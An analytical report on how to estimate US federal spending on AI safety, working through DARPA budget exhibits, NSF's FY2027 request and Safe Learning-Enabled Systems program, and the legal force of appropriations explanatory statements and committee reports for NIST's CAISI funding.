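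By the FY2020 book, the three projects' combined amount for FY2018 had fallen by $13.2 million, to $379.6 million. The AI project accounted for $12.9 million of the drop. A general charge on the whole element should have reduced the cybersecurity project most, since it was more than three times as large, but its amount rose slightly. The reason may appear in the change summary in the R-2 exhibit, where DARPA separates congressional cuts and additions from reprogramming and other transfers.

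For FY2020, DARPA had planned $90.8 million for the project but requested $161.2 million. Some of that increase could be relabeling, since an agency that renames a project may also move programs into it. But relabeling within the element cannot explain most of the increase, because the request for all three projects together was $65.6 million above the earlier plan. That additional money was either growth or funding for work transferred from other parts of DARPA.

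Between the two books, in 2018, DARPA also launched AI Next, a campaign that Forecast International puts at $2 billion. The larger requests fit that announcement, but the $2 billion cannot have come from this project alone. The project's FY2019 amount, FY2020 request and plans through FY2024 total $966 million over six years, less than half of the campaign. A headline figure of this kind covers programs in several projects and often several elements, so adding it to figures from the book would count the same money twice.

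The next big change came with the FY2026 request, when DARPA rearranged its elements. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* shows the amount for 0602303E falling to zero, and its *Defense Research Sciences* shows the same for 0601101E, the former element for basic research. DARPA had moved the work to new elements rather than ending its funding. One of these is 0602025E, where the AI project is now numbered MSL-05.

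The AI project kept its title in this move but changed its number, whereas in the FY2020 book it had kept its number but changed its title, so tracing it across both years requires following both. Math and Computer Sciences, a basic research project, also kept its title when its number changed from CCS-02 to EMR-01. Charts that software generates from element numbers are especially misleading. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, on the new basic research element, shows zero funding for every year from 2014 to 2025 and then $360.5 million, which gives the false impression that DARPA had only just begun to fund mathematics.

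The move also makes ANSR's figures harder to interpret. Forecast International, which credits them to the FY2026 book, attributes the drop from $19 million to $4 million to the program's realignment into MSL-05 and probably to its approaching end. The second explanation is more convincing, because moving a program to a new project does not make it cheaper. The move would explain the drop if DARPA left part of the program in an old element, but then $4 million would be only part of the FY2026 request. A reader can check this by searching the whole book for "ANSR".

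Program entries normally show three years, so the FY2026 book should begin with FY2024, and the $9.62 million for FY2023 probably comes from an older edition. The amounts for FY2024 and FY2025 are whole millions, which is more typical of plans than of a year that has closed. The four amounts add up to $46.6 million, but that total very likely mixes money DARPA had already committed with money it intended to spend.

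A program's entry stays in the budget books for a short time after its funding ends. GARD's last planned year was FY2024, the earliest year in the FY2026 book. Any amount for that year should therefore appear there, under the old element, and be gone from the FY2027 edition. After that, the offices that adopted GARD's tools pay to maintain them. A falling total for robustness programs at DARPA could therefore mean either that the military had lost interest in the subject or that it had started to use the results.

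### Where the amounts run out

The program entries are most useful when DARPA gives AI assurance its own named program, but assurance is often one task among several. HigherGov's summary lists AI assurance under the Math and Computer Sciences project, alongside AI-driven mathematics, the checking of scientific claims and better inventories of software components, and gives no amount for any of them. The smallest unit with a published total in that summary is the $360.5 million program element, which also funds research on field anesthesia and bloodstream infections.

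DARPA's AI safety total depends heavily on whether an estimate counts whole program elements or only named programs. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* describes another new element, with a request of $345.6 million for electronics, photonics, materials, AI and several other fields. Counting both elements in full because their descriptions mention AI would add $706 million to the total, almost all of it for unrelated work. Leaving both out would miss whatever they do spend on assurance. The better approach is to count named programs and report the rest as unknown.

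Searching for likely words doesn't solve the problem, because DARPA uses the same words for other things. Until the FY2020 book, the cybersecurity project next to IT-04 was titled Information Assurance and Survivability. DARPA requested $259.4 million for it for FY2019, more than three times the request for the AI project, but "assurance" there referred to protecting computers and networks. The cybersecurity work in the FY2026 request includes training AI agents to defend networks, whereas SABER is about the security of AI itself.

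Very small efforts tend to share a budget entry. DARPA funds early ideas through Advanced Research Concepts and young academics through its Young Faculty Award, both under Math and Computer Sciences. Either scheme could include a grant to study deception in language models, but the budget entry would describe only the scheme. The projects proposed for AI Forge, at $3 million or less, are also small enough to go unmentioned unless DARPA gives the program its own entry.

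DARPA also budgets separately for some of the cost of running programs. Each of the new elements for basic and applied research has a support project that pays for security, computer networks, contractors and outreach. HigherGov notes that DARPA allocates these costs proportionally across its research programs. ANSR's $4 million therefore probably excludes its share of them, whereas the amount for a NIST line includes at least the salaries of the people who do the work.

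The book describes the research but doesn't list who carries it out or what each participant receives. SRI, a nonprofit research institute in California, gives its ANSR funding as $5.4 million on its page *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. That would be about 12 percent of the program's four-year total, if both figures cover the same period. SRI also won a contract under AIQ on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a copy of the government's award notice. Contract records can fill in some of these details, but the amounts they list are already included in the program's budget.

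Some of DARPA's work is classified, and the budget book gives little more than its cost. The largest such entry in the FY2026 request is probably DAT-06, a project for classified programs in program element 0603467E. Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) puts the request for DAT-06 at $974.0 million. That is 56 percent of the whole element, which HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* puts at $1,733.5 million. The project and the element have almost the same name, so their amounts are easy to confuse.

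DAT-06's secret research is not all new, although the project has no funding in the columns for FY2024 and FY2025. Forecast International explains that DAT-06 and a sister project took over work that DARPA had previously placed under Network-Centric Warfare Technology. Some of that work may test how AI weapons fail or how an enemy could deceive them, and some may develop the weapons themselves. The public entry gives no basis for assigning any of the $974 million to AI safety, or for ruling out that tens of millions belong there.

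## The National Science Foundation's budget request

The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports basic research, mostly through grants to universities. Unlike DARPA, it publishes a total for AI across the whole agency. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists that total as $655.2 million. The total combines AI funding from across the directorates, the divisions that award NSF's grants, so the same money also appears in each directorate's own budget.

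### Two views of the same money

The two directorates most closely involved are Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) and Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which helps to turn research into products. In millions of dollars, NSF gives these figures:

| | FY2025 current plan | FY2026 | FY2027 request | Change from FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all of NSF | 965.2 | Not given | 655.2 | −32% |
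| CISE, all subjects | 932.7 | Not given | 346.3 | −63% |
| TIP, all subjects | 617.9 | Not given | 350.0 | −43% |
| AI within TIP | 113.3 | Not given | 72.2 | −36% |
| NSF discretionary total | 8,826.0 | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 | −55% |

The first row alone is the figure to use for AI at NSF. The sum of the first three rows for FY2027, $1,351.5 million, double-counts TIP's $72.2 million for AI and whatever CISE spends on AI. It also includes work on quantum computing, wireless networks and biotechnology.

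NSF warns in a footnote that its AI total may overlap with other topics. For example, a project on AI for factories could count toward both AI and advanced manufacturing. NSF also warns readers not to add up the TIP directorate's table of selected programs, where the overlaps are large. The table's FY2027 rows total $589 million, but the directorate and the small business program listed with it have only $458 million between them.

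CISE's table divides its budget into research, education and infrastructure, with no row for AI, so its AI spending is unknown. Even if CISE spent its entire $346.3 million on AI in FY2027 and TIP spent $72.2 million, other parts of NSF would have to supply $236.7 million, more than a third of the AI total. Some of that would pay for using AI in other sciences. The biology directorate plans to apply AI to biological questions, and the geosciences directorate wants AI methods for studying the Earth and finding minerals. It is therefore risky to assume that a fixed share of NSF's AI money goes to safety, because the total can grow when researchers in other sciences adopt machine learning.

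The FY2025 column shows the "current plan", meaning how NSF intended to divide its money, not what it finally committed. The request gives "actual" FY2025 figures by account, but not for AI. The actual figure for the main research account is $7,413.3 million, more than the $7,176.5 million appropriated, probably because NSF also used money left over from earlier years.

Congress set NSF's FY2026 account totals in January 2026, but the request NSF issued on 3 April does not divide the money by directorate or subject, and lists AI and every directorate as "TBD". AI would receive about $940 million in FY2026 if it kept its FY2025 share of the research and education accounts. That figure covers all AI work, most of which has nothing to do with safety. NSF has two years to commit money from its research account, so it can award FY2026 grants until 30 September 2027.

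### Passages on safe and robust AI

A search of the request for words such as "safe", "trustworthy", "robust", "secure" and "interpretable" leads to these passages on relevant work:

| Part of the request | Work described | Closest amount for FY2027 | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chapter | Interpretability, control and robustness of AI-based decision-making | $655.2 million for all AI | Broad, possibly narrow |
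| AI chapter | The interplay of AI and cybersecurity | $655.2 million for all AI | Partly broad |
| Engineering directorate | Safe and secure AI-enabled systems for healthcare, robotics, transportation and other uses | $185.2 million for the directorate | Broad |
| TIP | Secure test beds for designing, evaluating and deploying AI | $50.0 million for test beds | Partly broad |
| List of research centers | Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, University of Maryland | None in the list | Broad |
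| Table of authorizing laws | Research on manipulated or synthetic content | None | Borderline |

The request gives a separate amount only for the test beds, and the case for counting that money as safety spending is weak. "Secure" describes the places where researchers would work, and NSF's stated purpose is to help researchers build prototypes and bring them to market. Some of the evaluation could involve safety, but NSF sets no money aside for safety evaluation.

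The most relevant passage lists interpretability, control and robustness as one of about ten research topics in a single sentence, alongside computer vision, robotics and new kinds of hardware. Spending on this topic can't be estimated by dividing the $655.2 million AI total by ten, because NSF doesn't say that the topics receive equal amounts and the total also pays for education and computing infrastructure.

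NSF describes the goals of its AI funding as better AI systems, scientific discovery, innovation and economic growth. It does not mention preventing serious harm, so the passage belongs in the broad count. "Control" is as ambiguous here as in DARPA's AI Forge notice, which has a very similar list of topics. A guide for applicants by Granted links AI Forge to both NSF and DARPA. If the two agencies fund projects jointly, an estimate should count each grant only once.

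Keyword searches produce false matches here, as they do in DARPA's documents. The only row in TIP's table with "safe" in its name is "Safe-OSE", which shares a request of $22.0 million with a related program. The title of its call for proposals, the National Science Foundation's *Safety, Security, and Privacy of Open-Source Ecosystems (Safe-OSE)* (2024), shows that it concerns open-source software. A program called SECURE protects research from foreign interference, and "robustness" appears in the name of a biology institute at Purdue University.

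The AI chapter itself never uses the words "safe", "safety" or "trustworthy". In the FY2027 request, NSF instead links its AI research to American leadership and to the White House's AI Action Plan. In February 2023, by contrast, NSF called the safety of AI systems "extremely important" when it invited proposals for research on the subject, and its director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, later described safety as "paramount" to the responsible development of AI.

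Part of this contrast comes from the documents' different purposes. A call for proposals on AI safety was bound to use the word "safety" often, whereas NSF writes its budget request to win money from Congress for an administration's priorities. The change in wording is also poor evidence that the research has stopped, because interpretability and robustness were part of what NSF called safety research in 2023 and are still on its list.

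### Secure cyberspace as a borderline case

NSF funds research on the security and privacy of computer systems through a separate investment called Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC). The name contains two of the search terms, but much of the research, such as work on encryption and network security, has little to do with AI. The list of acronyms in the FY2027 request includes SaTC among NSF's agency-wide investments, but the table of contents shows no chapter on it.

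SaTC grants for research on attacks against AI, such as planting a hidden flaw in a model's training data, belong in the broad count, as DARPA's GARD program does. NSF's dedicated safety program excluded research on protecting AI systems from adversaries, so researchers who wanted to do such work had to look elsewhere at NSF, and SaTC was an obvious place to apply.

It makes sense to count only the individual SaTC grants on AI security. The SaTC total would give only an upper limit, probably a very loose one. CyberCorps, a scholarship program that trains cybersecurity professionals, should be left out of both counts. NSF requests $21.7 million for it in FY2027, down from $72.1 million in the FY2025 plan.

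### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The clearest example of AI safety funding at NSF is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program it ran with private partners Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on 27 February 2023. A learning-enabled system is one that uses machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a program that helps doctors make decisions.

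NSF argued that ordinary testing gives limited assurance about such systems. Developers usually check a model against a fixed set of examples, but conditions can arise that the examples don't cover. Applicants had to define what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and provide rigorous evidence from experiments or mathematical proof. NSF also said it might be necessary to inspect a model's internal logic for behavior that testing from the outside would miss.

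The program counted crashes and wrong answers as failures, along with unjustified confidence in unfamiliar situations and skillful pursuit of a goal nobody intended. The last of these is central to worries about advanced AI. The program excluded proposals that would make a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate.

NSF later named 11 projects in *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. Many involve physical systems. A team at Princeton University would build a supervisor that watches robots and steps in when necessary. Researchers at the University of Virginia would use rare but realistic road scenarios to find faults in autonomous vehicle software. Another project concerns power systems.

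Two projects come closer to the narrow definition. Harvard researchers would look for mathematical assurance that generative AI, such as ChatGPT, will not stray from its intended behavior in the near and long term. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois would check and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences, partly to align them with human values. At the average of about $1 million per project, the two would total roughly $2 million.

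Open Philanthropy placed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, which would put the whole program in the narrow count. NSF's description is broader, ranging from healthcare to criminal justice, and most of the projects concern robots, vehicles and similar systems. NSF's description is the better guide for estimating federal spending, so the program belongs in the broad count, though its two projects on generative AI might belong in the narrow count.

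### Why $20 million was never a budget figure

The call for proposals gives an "anticipated funding amount" of $20 million, with $10 million for FY2023 and $10 million for FY2024. This figure is an estimate for researchers deciding whether to apply, not the program's budget, and NSF made it subject to the availability of funds. NSF published the call seven months before FY2024 began, when it could not know what Congress would provide for that year.

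NSF appears to have set the amount by assuming it would make every planned award at the maximum size. At each of two deadlines, it planned to make up to five awards of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million. If every award reached its maximum, the total would be $10 million, which matches the published figure. NSF could have spent less if it received few good proposals.

The announced awards did not match that plan either. NSF had expected nine per year and announced 11, worth $10.9 million in total. Cooper (2024) reported the announcement on 28 June 2024. That date would fit the second deadline, in January 2024, but agencies can announce grants long after making them, and the announcement does not connect the projects to either deadline. The $10.9 million could be one round of a program that cost about $20 million, or nearly everything NSF awarded.

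The National Science Foundation (NSF) warned applicants that only a grants and agreements officer could commit its money, and not to take discussions with program staff as a commitment. An estimate should therefore count the amounts in signed awards, which NSF's award database lists individually.

The anticipated amount is not a request to Congress either. The FY2027 request has no row for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in its AI table or its CISE table. At $10 million a year, the program would have equaled about 1 percent of NSF's planned AI funding for FY2025, too small to notice in a table that divides CISE into three parts.

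The program has also stopped accepting proposals. It covered only FY2023 and FY2024, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) now marks the program's page as archived. Some of the research is probably still under way, because projects could last up to four years. NSF planned to make the awards as standard grants, for which it normally commits the full amount at the start. A project that began in late 2024 could therefore employ researchers until 2028 without creating any new obligation in FY2026. An estimate of FY2026 obligations should count the program as zero unless NSF added money to an existing award.

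Researchers can still submit similar ideas to NSF's regular programs, but without money set aside for safety, they compete with proposals on every other topic. At the funding level in its FY2027 request, NSF estimates that it would fund 7 percent of research grant proposals, compared with 18 percent in the FY2025 plan, and that the number of research grants would fall from 5,800 to 2,100.

### The private share

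Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers through the program. If this was the only private contribution, public funds made up the other $15 million of the anticipated $20 million. Good Ventures was also a named partner, but it is unclear whether it gave money beyond that grant.

It is harder to separate the public share of the announced $10.9 million. The announcement's title describes it all as NSF's investment and doesn't mention how much came from the partners. Assuming that private money totaled $5 million, these are the possibilities:

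| Private money in the 11 awards | Public money |
|---|---|
| None | $10.9 million |
| A quarter of each award | $8.2 million |
| The full $5 million | $5.9 million |

Treating the whole announced amount as federal spending could therefore overstate the public contribution by $5 million, equal to 85 percent of the lowest figure in the table. Adding government and philanthropic spending together would then count the $5 million twice, once as a gift in Open Philanthropy's records and again as grants to universities in NSF's.

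The acknowledgments in individual papers don't show whose money funded the work, because NSF required every recipient to acknowledge support from NSF and, "in part", from the two partners, whatever the source of the money in that particular award. The partners could observe the review of proposals and read the results, but NSF chose the winners. It is reasonable to call this an NSF program, as long as nobody assumes that taxpayers paid for all of it.

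NSF's main summary table also includes gifts. Under mandatory funding, a "Donations" row lists $40.0 million for each of FY2025, FY2026 and FY2027. The identical amounts suggest a planning assumption rather than a record of gifts received. The table names no donors or purposes. NSF includes this row in its "total budgetary resources", which were $9,054.9 million in the FY2025 plan. Using the discretionary total of $8,826.0 million avoids mixing gifts with appropriations.

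The National AI Research Institutes, a group of 22 university-based centers that includes the Maryland institute, also receive money from sources other than NSF, which NSF estimates at $41 million in 2025. Their partners include companies and other federal agencies. Money from a company is not public spending, and money from another agency may already be counted in that agency's total. Anyone who finds an institute's full budget on its website therefore has to identify who paid each part before adding it to an NSF figure.

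### How cuts and reorganization affect comparisons

The FY2027 request would cut AI funding by $310 million, or about a third. AI's share of NSF's discretionary budget would still rise from 10.9 percent to 16.5 percent, because NSF proposes proportionally larger cuts elsewhere. The same table therefore supports both the claim that the administration is cutting AI research and the claim that it is favoring AI over other research.

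For FY2026 the administration requested $3,903.2 million for NSF, and Congress provided $8,750.0 million, more than twice as much. The FY2027 request is only $60 million above the FY2026 request. The *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) from COSSA, a group that represents social scientists, reports that the House committee's bill would give NSF $7.0 billion. The $655.2 million in NSF's request for AI is therefore a poor forecast of FY2027 spending, and an even worse substitute for the missing FY2026 figure.

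NSF also wants to close its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which had $150 million in the FY2025 plan, excluding the statistics center. The closure could affect a broad estimate of AI safety spending, since research on how people use and trust AI may fall under social science. NSF says that continuing grants that match the administration's priorities would move to other parts of the agency, much as DARPA's AI project moved between program elements. COSSA notes that the House bill neither supports nor rejects the closure.

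The largest change in the accounts is NSF's proposal to move STEM education, which has had its own appropriation, into the main research account. To make the years comparable, NSF combines the two accounts for earlier years, so the summary table shows $8,114.8 million for research in FY2026. Congress appropriated that sum as $7,176.5 million for research and $938.3 million for education. NSF prints both versions in the same document, and a reader who takes the FY2026 figure from one table and the FY2027 figure from another can get the size of the cut wrong.

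The House bill would provide $6,440.1 million for the research account, a 20.6 percent cut from FY2026 when STEM education is included in both years. COSSA's table lists the cut as 10.3 percent because the House bill moves STEM education into that account, while the table's FY2026 figure leaves it out.

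## Appropriations acts, committee reports and explanatory statements

Appropriations acts show how much Congress granted in response to agencies' budget requests, but they contain little about AI. The FY2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's main research account, STRS, $1,249,239,000 in a single paragraph that does not mention AI.

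The statute allows NIST to transfer at most $9 million to a working capital fund and spend at most $5,000 on official receptions. It requires NIST to give $405,331,366 to projects that members of Congress selected. NIST can spend the remaining $843.9 million on any laboratory work that its governing laws allow, and the money has no expiry date. The statute would therefore allow NIST to spend a large part of this money on testing AI systems, or almost none.

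The amounts for AI are in the explanatory statement. Negotiators released the text on 5 January 2026, and the House passed the bill on 8 January. House Rules Committee Democrats' page *H.R. 6938* (2026) has two versions of the statement for Division A, which covers the Commerce Department and the science agencies; the second is a revision dated 7 January. The act refers to the statement printed in the House section of the Congressional Record on or about that date, so the Record is the copy to cite. For account totals alone, the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) is quicker to use because it puts the request, the House and Senate amounts and the enacted amounts in one table.

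### How much legal force the statement has

Section 4 of the act gives the explanatory statement the same effect "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference". A conference committee is a temporary committee of both chambers that settles differences between their bills, and its members traditionally explained their agreement in a joint statement. Congressional leaders now often negotiate without a formal conference, and a clause like section 4 gives their explanatory statement the same standing.

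Section 4 gives the explanatory statement the same effect as a conference statement, which explains a law but is not itself law. Section 4 therefore does not make every amount in the explanatory statement legally binding.

The leading case is *Lincoln v. Vigil*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1993. The Indian Health Service had used part of a lump-sum appropriation to run a program in the Southwest for children with disabilities. Congress knew about the program from hearings and committee reports but had never named it in an appropriations act. When the Service stopped treating children through the program in 1985, families sued. The Court held that judges could not review how an agency divides a lump sum among purposes the statute permits. It added that expectations in committee reports do not create legal requirements.

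The Court drew on a 1975 GAO decision about fighter aircraft. Conference negotiators had told the Navy to adapt the fighter the Air Force had chosen, but the Navy picked a different design, which became the F-18. A losing manufacturer protested. GAO found that the Navy had broken no law, because the instruction was not in the statute.

By the same reasoning, NIST would not break the appropriations act by spending less on AI than the statement calls for, and an AI company or advocacy group could not use the statement to force NIST to spend more.

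Congress can make part of an explanatory statement binding by referring to it in the act. The act requires NIST to fund the $405.3 million in selected projects in the amounts given in the statement's table. It also requires the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to use $4,862,168,110, most of its operating budget, as the statement's tables specify. The amounts for AI testing therefore lack the legal force of the tables for weather and fisheries programs.

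### Why agencies usually comply

Agencies have practical reasons to follow the statement anyway. The committees that wrote it will decide on the agencies' next budgets, and if an agency disregards an instruction, the committees can put it into the next act or cut the account.

Section 505 also gives the statement some indirect legal force. The Senate Appropriations Committee's report on the FY2026 bill, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), explains that an agency must give 30 days' notice before it moves more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less, between programs, projects or activities. For a $10 million program, both limits are $500,000. If CAISI counts as a program for this purpose, NIST would have to notify the committees before moving more than 5 percent of CAISI's money. An agency that skipped the notice would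 violate the act, even though the amount it departed from appeared only in the statement.

The committee measures such changes against the bill and the statement or, where Congress gave no direction, against the administration's budget request. The FY2026 instructions on AI matter because NIST's request for that year gave no amount for AI. Without the statement, there would have been no published figure to measure a change against.

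The final agreement appears to go further. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* (2026), a summary of the act's technology funding, quotes a rule that agencies may not reduce or reprogram listed activities "without prior approval of the Committees". Such a rule has doubtful legal force because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can control executive decisions only by passing laws. Administrations have since tended to treat approval requirements as requirements to notify the committees, but agencies often wait for approval anyway because they need the committees' goodwill.

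Agencies do not always provide what Congress requires. The Senate committee complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation had failed to provide substantive spending plans for FY2025, although the law required them, and it reduced the three agencies' freedom to transfer money in response. A year later, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) was still waiting for briefings that the FY2026 statement had required from the Commerce Department on weather satellites and semiconductor awards. Neither complaint was about AI, but both involved the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

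### How to read the wording

Appropriators use a fairly stable vocabulary, and the choice of phrase can matter as much as the amount.

| Wording | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Not less than" or "no less than" | A minimum. The agency may spend more. | $16.4 million for enforcing trade duties against China, in the FY2026 act |
| "Up to" or "not to exceed" | A maximum. The agency may spend less, or nothing. | $6 million for standards on screening synthetic DNA and RNA, in the House committee's FY2027 report |
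| "Provides" with a plain amount | The sum the committee intends for the purpose | $6 million for CAISI, in the Senate committee's FY2026 report |
| "An amount equal to the fiscal year 2024 enacted level" | A sum that the reader must find in an older document | NIST's basic AI research, in the Senate report |
| "Within funds provided" | No additional money. The agency uses what it already has. | Workshops on uses of quantum technology, in the Senate report |
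| "Directs" | An instruction that the committee expects the agency to carry out | Assessing AI models from foreign adversaries, in the Senate report |
| "Encourages", "urges" or "supports" | A preference that the agency may weigh against others | Testing the most capable AI models before release, in the Senate report |

The same words have different force in different documents. The Commerce Department must spend at least $16.4 million on trade enforcement because the act sets that minimum. If the minimum were in the explanatory statement instead, it would be an instruction backed by the pressures described above.

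The phrase "up to" causes the most trouble for estimates because people tend to drop it. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, House members urged appropriators to fund NIST fully in FY2027. They wrote that Congress had provided $55 million for NIST's AI research the year before, "with $10 million allocated" to CAISI. The negotiators had set the $55 million as a minimum and the $10 million as a maximum, a distinction that a researcher who copies the figures from the letter would miss.

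### Money for the institute since FY2024

The following table shows what appropriators have written about NIST's AI work and about the institute itself.

| Fiscal year and document | NIST's AI work | AISI or CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, explanatory statement | See the discussion of the FY2024 level below | Reportedly up to $10 million |
| 2025, full-year continuing resolution | No new amount | No new amount |
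| 2026, Senate committee report | FY2024 level for basic research | $6 million |
| 2026, explanatory statement | At least $55 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2027, House committee report | No overall amount | Up to $15 million |

The US AI Safety Institute first went through the appropriations process in FY2024. Accounts from the time describe an allocation of up to $10 million to establish it. That wording is worth checking against the statement that accompanied Public Law 118-42, because if the statement does say "up to", NIST may have spent much less.

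For FY2025, NIST sought an additional $47.7 million for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's January memo, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), urged Congress to provide all of it. Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution with no explanatory statement to divide the accounts. The conditions in the FY2024 act generally continued, but the detailed instructions in the FY2024 statement were at most a guide to what Congress expected. Congress required agencies to submit spending plans, which could have supplied the missing detail, but the Commerce Department's plan lacked the substance that the Senate committee wanted. Congressional documents therefore reveal less about the institute for FY2025 than for any other year.

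In the Senate's FY2026 report, the committee set funding for AI, quantum science, cybersecurity and several other subjects at the FY2024 level rather than the FY2025 level, probably because FY2024 was the last year with detailed allocations.

This makes it hard to compare the Senate proposal with the final agreement. The committee provided $6 million for CAISI and, "in addition", the FY2024 level for NIST's basic AI research. If that level was close to the $35.0 million base in NIST's FY2025 request, the committee's total was about $41 million. If it was closer to the $51.0 million that NIST now reports for FY2025, the total was about $57 million. The final minimum of $55 million could be a large increase over the Senate's proposal or a small cut.

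The same uncertainty affects the $6 million. It would be a reduction from the earlier $10 million if it was meant to cover all of CAISI's costs. But the committee said it was expanding NIST's AI work, and its FY2024 amount for basic research might already have included some of the institute's existing budget.

### The $55 million that CAISI did not receive

In the final FY2026 explanatory statement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, negotiators set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's continuing AI research and measurement science. They allowed up to $10 million to expand this work through CAISI. Some reports have since said that CAISI received the full $55 million, more than five times its maximum.

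CAISI's $10 million is very likely part of the $55 million, though this is not obvious, and an estimate that adds the two very likely counts CAISI twice. The House members' letter describes the $10 million as part of the larger amount, and NIST's figures are consistent with that. NIST assigned $56.0 million to its AI line in FY2026 and reported a base of $11 million for CAISI. If the two amounts in the statement were separate, NIST could have been expected to spend up to $65 million, well above its AI line.

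NIST's $11 million for CAISI is also $1 million above the maximum in the statement. The limit applies to money for expanding NIST's work through CAISI, and NIST may be paying for some existing staff from the rest of the AI budget. It may also have rounded the figure or adjusted it slightly after the act passed. Exceeding the limit would not by itself violate the act, because the limit is only in the statement. But if NIST reprogrammed the extra $1 million from another program, the amount would be large enough to require notice under section 505.

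The Senate committee may be one reason NIST published the $11 million figure. In its report, the committee told agencies requesting an increase for FY2027 to describe the existing program as well as what the new money would buy. NIST did this when it said its requested increase would build on an $11 million base.

The account total can also be misleading about AI funding. Federal Budget IQ describes the $1.25 billion for STRS as an increase of $392 million over FY2025. But projects selected by members of Congress, which were absent in FY2025, account for more than the increase. The total for NIST's laboratories fell slightly, so any growth in AI funding had to come from within that smaller amount.

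### An instruction to test for catastrophic harm

The Senate Appropriations Committee's FY2026 report is unusually direct about dangerous AI. Under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations", the committee directs NIST to prioritize work on "AI capabilities with the potential to cause large-scale catastrophic harm" through evaluation, auditing and red-teaming. The committee used the word "safety" in its heading even though the Commerce Department had removed it from the name of the AI Safety Institute.

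The instruction closely matches the narrow definition of AI safety. Just before it, the committee mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security, and commends NIST for asking the public how to design red-teaming exercises for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An advanced model could contribute to serious harm in all of these areas.

The paragraph directing NIST to prioritize biological and cyber tests does not specify an amount for them. The $6 million for CAISI appears in the preceding paragraph and covers AI research, standards and testing in general. The directive applies to NIST as a whole, and "prioritize" calls for a change in the order of work rather than a new program. NIST could comply by assigning its existing staff and computers to these tests first.

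This passage is evidence that Congress's appropriators saw preventing serious harm as one purpose of CAISI's testing. It supports including CAISI's tests for dangerous capabilities in the narrow count, once another document shows what they cost. Some people would include the entire $6 million, and the heading supports them because it covers both the money and the instruction. But CAISI also writes guidelines and promotes technical standards, which may have little to do with catastrophe, and the committee did not require NIST to spend any particular share on the worst risks.

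The committee directs NIST to prioritize catastrophic risks, but only encourages it to build the capacity to test the most capable models before their release. This wording suggests that the committee considered the second task optional. That task is probably also the more expensive one, because it needs computing power, secure facilities and agreements with companies.

The same report has several other passages on AI, nearly all of them without money:

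| Subject in the Senate's FY2026 report | Committee's wording | Separate amount | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's research, standards and testing | "Provides" | $6 million | Partly narrow |
| Capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm | "Directs" | None | Narrow |
| Accuracy, robustness and interpretability of models | "Supports" | None | Broad |
| National security risks of foreign models | "Directs" | None | Partly narrow |
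| Tools to stop AI from helping to create pandemic pathogens | "Directs" | None | Narrow |
| Database of synthetic content | "Supports" | None | Borderline |
| Prize for detecting synthetic content | "Encourages" | None | Borderline |
| AI-enabled fraud and scams | "Encourages" | None | Borderline |

Together, the work described in these passages would cost much more than $6 million. NIST would have to pay for most of it from its basic AI funding or from other laboratory programs, such as biotechnology. The number of instructions is therefore a poor measure of spending. A committee can add a paragraph without using any of its budget, and members have good reason to request one on a subject they care about.

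Instructions in a committee's report also do not automatically carry over into the final agreement. Negotiators usually include a sentence near the start of the explanatory statement that adopts the earlier reports except where the statement contradicts them. For example, negotiators of a different FY2026 act wrote in the Congressional Record (2026) that House report language "carries the same weight" as their own unless they had specified otherwise. For NIST, the relevant sentence is in the introduction to Division A. If it adopts Senate Report 119-44, the instruction on catastrophic harm has the same standing as the rest of the statement. Otherwise the instruction records only what one committee wanted in July 2025. The Senate's $6 million for CAISI does not apply in either case, because the negotiators replaced it with their own figure.

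### Instructions for the NSF and the Defense Department

The same agreement gave the National Science Foundation $30 million for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, according to Federal Budget IQ. The resource gives researchers access to computing power, data and AI models, which they can use to study how models fail, but also to design new materials or process satellite images. The $30 million funds AI research infrastructure, so even the broad count should include only the part used for safety projects.

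Negotiators told NSF to distribute its research money "equitably" among its directorates, a less conspicuous instruction that may matter more for estimating NSF's AI spending. The rough figure of $940 million for AI at NSF in FY2026 is based on the assumption that AI kept its share from the previous year. The instruction makes that assumption somewhat safer because it discourages NSF from moving large sums from other sciences to AI. It is still weak evidence, because "equitably" is not a formula and each directorate can change how much of its budget it devotes to AI.

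For defense research, by contrast, the explanatory statement starts from the Defense Department's request and lists Congress's changes, usually by program element and with a brief reason. Elements that Congress didn't change normally keep the requested amount. The statement helps readers track large adjustments, but it may not mention a program as small as ANSR.

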